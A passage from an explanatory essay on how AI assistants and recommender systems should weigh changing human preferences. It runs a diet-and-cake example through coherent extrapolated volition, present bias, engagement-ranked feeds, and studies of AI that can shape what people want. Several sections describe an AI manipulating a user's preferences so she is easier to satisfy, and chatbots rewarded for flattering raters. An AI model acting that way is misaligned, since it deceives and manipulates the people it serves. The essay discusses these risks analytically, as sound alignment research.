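He also suggested that extrapolated wishes should have more power to prevent things than to bring them about, especially when present people couldn't understand the reasons for those wishes. If our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, he thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. While writing the essay, he changed his mind about building this rule in from the start. The rule doesn't help much with Nora, because "don't eat the cake" and "don't take my cake away" are both requests to prevent something.

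Yudkowsky gives simpler advice to people helping each other, which is not to go beyond what a friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky thought a powerful genie needed different precautions, since granting a dangerous wish after a warning could amount to murder. An assistant that orders food is much more like the friend than the genie, so it should remind Nora of what she said on Monday and then order the cake. He also expected a superintelligence guided by humankind's volition to set a few background rules rather than manage individual lives.

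### What might extrapolation throw away?

The LessWrong post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a forager, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know how an abstract pattern of cells will develop. With a different upbringing, the forager might have become the scientist. The post therefore argues that no set of values is "really" the forager's, and that extrapolation would replace his values with new ones. Knowledge can also spoil a pleasure, as when somebody who already knows a film no longer wants to watch it.

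One commenter replied that the AI would ask the idealised self what the present self should want, not what the idealised self wants for itself. A person can recommend a film that they have no desire to see again. This reply works for the film, but the forager's case is harder because his idealised self has to value a pleasure it may no longer share. An idealised Nora who no longer craved cake might remember it fondly or consider it worthless, and knowing more facts wouldn't determine which.

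Another commenter thought the forager and the scientist might share deeper goals, such as status. That may be true, but an AI couldn't use a goal as general as status to decide whether to offer someone a hunt or a proof.

The post also expresses a fear that research would lose its value if a machine could already answer every question. Others replied that the machine could decline to answer, and that people enjoy games even though the problems in them are artificial. If people value making discoveries themselves, an accurate extrapolation of their preferences should include that.

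Another comment imagined a paradise for dogs in which people had removed the dogs' urge to dominate each other. The dogs probably wouldn't complain afterwards, but someone replied that this shouldn't be confused with what they would willingly choose. An AI could similarly remove either Nora's taste for cake or her concern about her health. She might be content afterwards either way, so her contentment can't show which change was right.

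### Does the reflective self deserve priority?

Many behavioural economists treat a person's long-run preferences as the real ones and giving in to temptation as a mistake. Suppose Nora is on a diet and will be offered cake on Friday. Eating it is worth 6 to her on Friday, and skipping it is worth 10 later on, but she gives anything that isn't immediate half its full value. On Monday both rewards are in the future, so she compares 3 with 5 and plans to skip the cake. On Friday the cake is immediate, so she compares 6 with 5 and eats it. An economist who regards the extra weight on the present as an error compares the full values, 6 and 10, and concludes that she should have kept to her diet.

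The economist Bryan Caplan argues that predictably changing one's mind in this way is a strong sign of irrationality. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Present Bias and Time Preference* (2020), disagree. They think that people are still negotiating between a desire to indulge and a desire to wait, and that rational people don't have to finish negotiating before they start making choices. A reversal may also show that someone has learned something, such as that a diet is harder than they expected. Breaking one plan may show them that they need a different one.

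Rizzo and Whitman are right that inconsistency alone doesn't tell us which preference to correct. Nora would also be consistent if she planned on Monday to eat the cake. A better reason to favor her Monday preference is that both outcomes are still in the future on Monday, so neither has the advantage of being immediate. But on Friday she knows how hungry the diet has made her, which she could only guess at on Monday.

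They concede that someone who keeps making and breaking the same plan might have failed to learn, and that addiction may be an example. This suggests that an assistant could look for repetition. If Nora has eaten the cake every Friday for a year, regretted it every Saturday and asked for help again every Monday, it is much harder to believe that she is still finding out what she wants than it would be after one broken diet.

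### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies already face a version of this problem, because they infer what users want from what users do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare them to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

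In their model, a user sees one item after another. The user's reflective side gets an average value of v from each item while it is interested, and gives up W by not doing something else. After each item it stays interested with probability q. The impulsive side carries on automatically with probability p after each item, whether or not the reflective side wants to stop. The expected utility of a visit, as the reflective side judges it, is

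(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and the expected number of items is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wants, and the second covers those they consume after losing interest. The table uses v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the user wants five items on average.

| Chance of carrying on by impulse (p) | Expected items | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
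| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 | 0 |

As the content becomes more tempting, the user stays longer and gets less out of it. In the last row, a visit would have an expected utility of −4, so the user gives up the platform. A company that only wanted to make its users happy could still cause this if it judged their happiness by how long they stayed. It could also get ten items per visit by making its content more interesting, with q = 0.9 and p = 0, and the utility would then be 10 instead of 0. The company can't tell from the length of the visit which kind of change it has made.

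Temptation isn't always harmful in the model, since tempting items may also be better ones. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's actual preferences, so the utility column leaves out whatever the impulsive side enjoys. At p = 5/6, the user consumes five unwanted items and loses 1 unit of utility on each. If the impulsive side's pleasure counted and was worth 1 per item, those items would do no net harm. The model therefore shows what follows from giving the reflective side priority, but gives no independent reason to do so.

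Surveys of users find a gap between what holds their attention and what they say they want, though its size varies. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 users of Twitter, now X. They collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed, then asked whether people wanted to see posts like these.

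Users' stated preferences slightly favored the engagement ranking overall. They rated its posts 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings varied) higher than those in the chronological feed, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement ranking also selected angrier posts and made readers feel angrier, although it made them a little happier too.

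Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 posts by their answers. The new feed was less angry and partisan, but mainly because it had fewer posts from the other political side. It contained about as much hostility towards that side as before. What people say they want may therefore be no wiser than what they click on. Their answers are poor evidence about long-term preferences, because they answered about one post at a time and nobody asked them how they would feel in a year.

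Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a broader measure in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in the users' feeds. According to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that fitted them. Because hedonism is one of the 19 values, serving someone's stated values doesn't always mean putting long-term goals ahead of immediate pleasure.

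Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 young adults to build a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants found these feeds more satisfying and higher in quality than one designed for engagement. The researchers had chosen people who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable posts, so the study can't show how common this gap is. People may also choose more sensibly for somebody else than for themselves.

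### When the AI can change what people want

An AI may be able to change Nora's preferences as well as serve them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) discusses a similar woman, who asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health. She would then eat badly without guilt and be satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

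Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count. The table applies them to Nora.

| What the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Her preferences at each moment | It gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Her final preferences | It can ignore everything she wanted earlier |
| Her initial preferences | It holds her to the diet after she has good reason to stop |
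| The preferences she would have had without the AI | It can't help her to develop better ones |
| Her preferences at each moment, without influencing them | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her immediate preferences only | It is less useful and may still influence her |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Whatever all her possible preferences rate at least as highly as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

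Coherent extrapolated volition is in the seventh row. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles the second row, and may reward the chatbot for flattering the raters.

An AI that serves a person's initial preferences may still change them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though by then he would want to stop.

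The AI's choice also depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose persuading Nora to stop worrying takes away 20 points of satisfaction at first and then adds 1 point a week. An AI that adds up her satisfaction over ten weeks will leave her alone, while one that adds it up over a year will persuade her. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases where a person's preferences can change only once. If the changed person is easier to satisfy on average, an AI that serves whatever preferences the person has at each moment will have a reason to cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

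Short horizons also have dangers. An AI that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets attention now, while a more patient AI may avoid it because it loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Developers therefore can't remove every incentive to influence people just by changing how patient an AI is.

Later work has looked for ways to regulate this influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system which ties people closely to their past preferences will suit those people less and less as the world changes. It cites Kanwal and Tran (2026), who argue that alignment research should focus on how AI affects the way people's values develop over the long term.

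*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. For example, if Nora would otherwise choose cake on 30% of Fridays, the rules might let an assistant move that figure by at most two percentage points a month and ten in total. The monthly limit would prevent sudden manipulation, and the total limit would prevent a slow drift.

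The effect of the limits then depends on the baseline. If Nora would have spent those months looking at advertisements for cake, keeping her close to the baseline would preserve the advertisers' influence. She might also ask the assistant to help her lose her taste for cake altogether, and the limits would restrict that help as much as manipulation.
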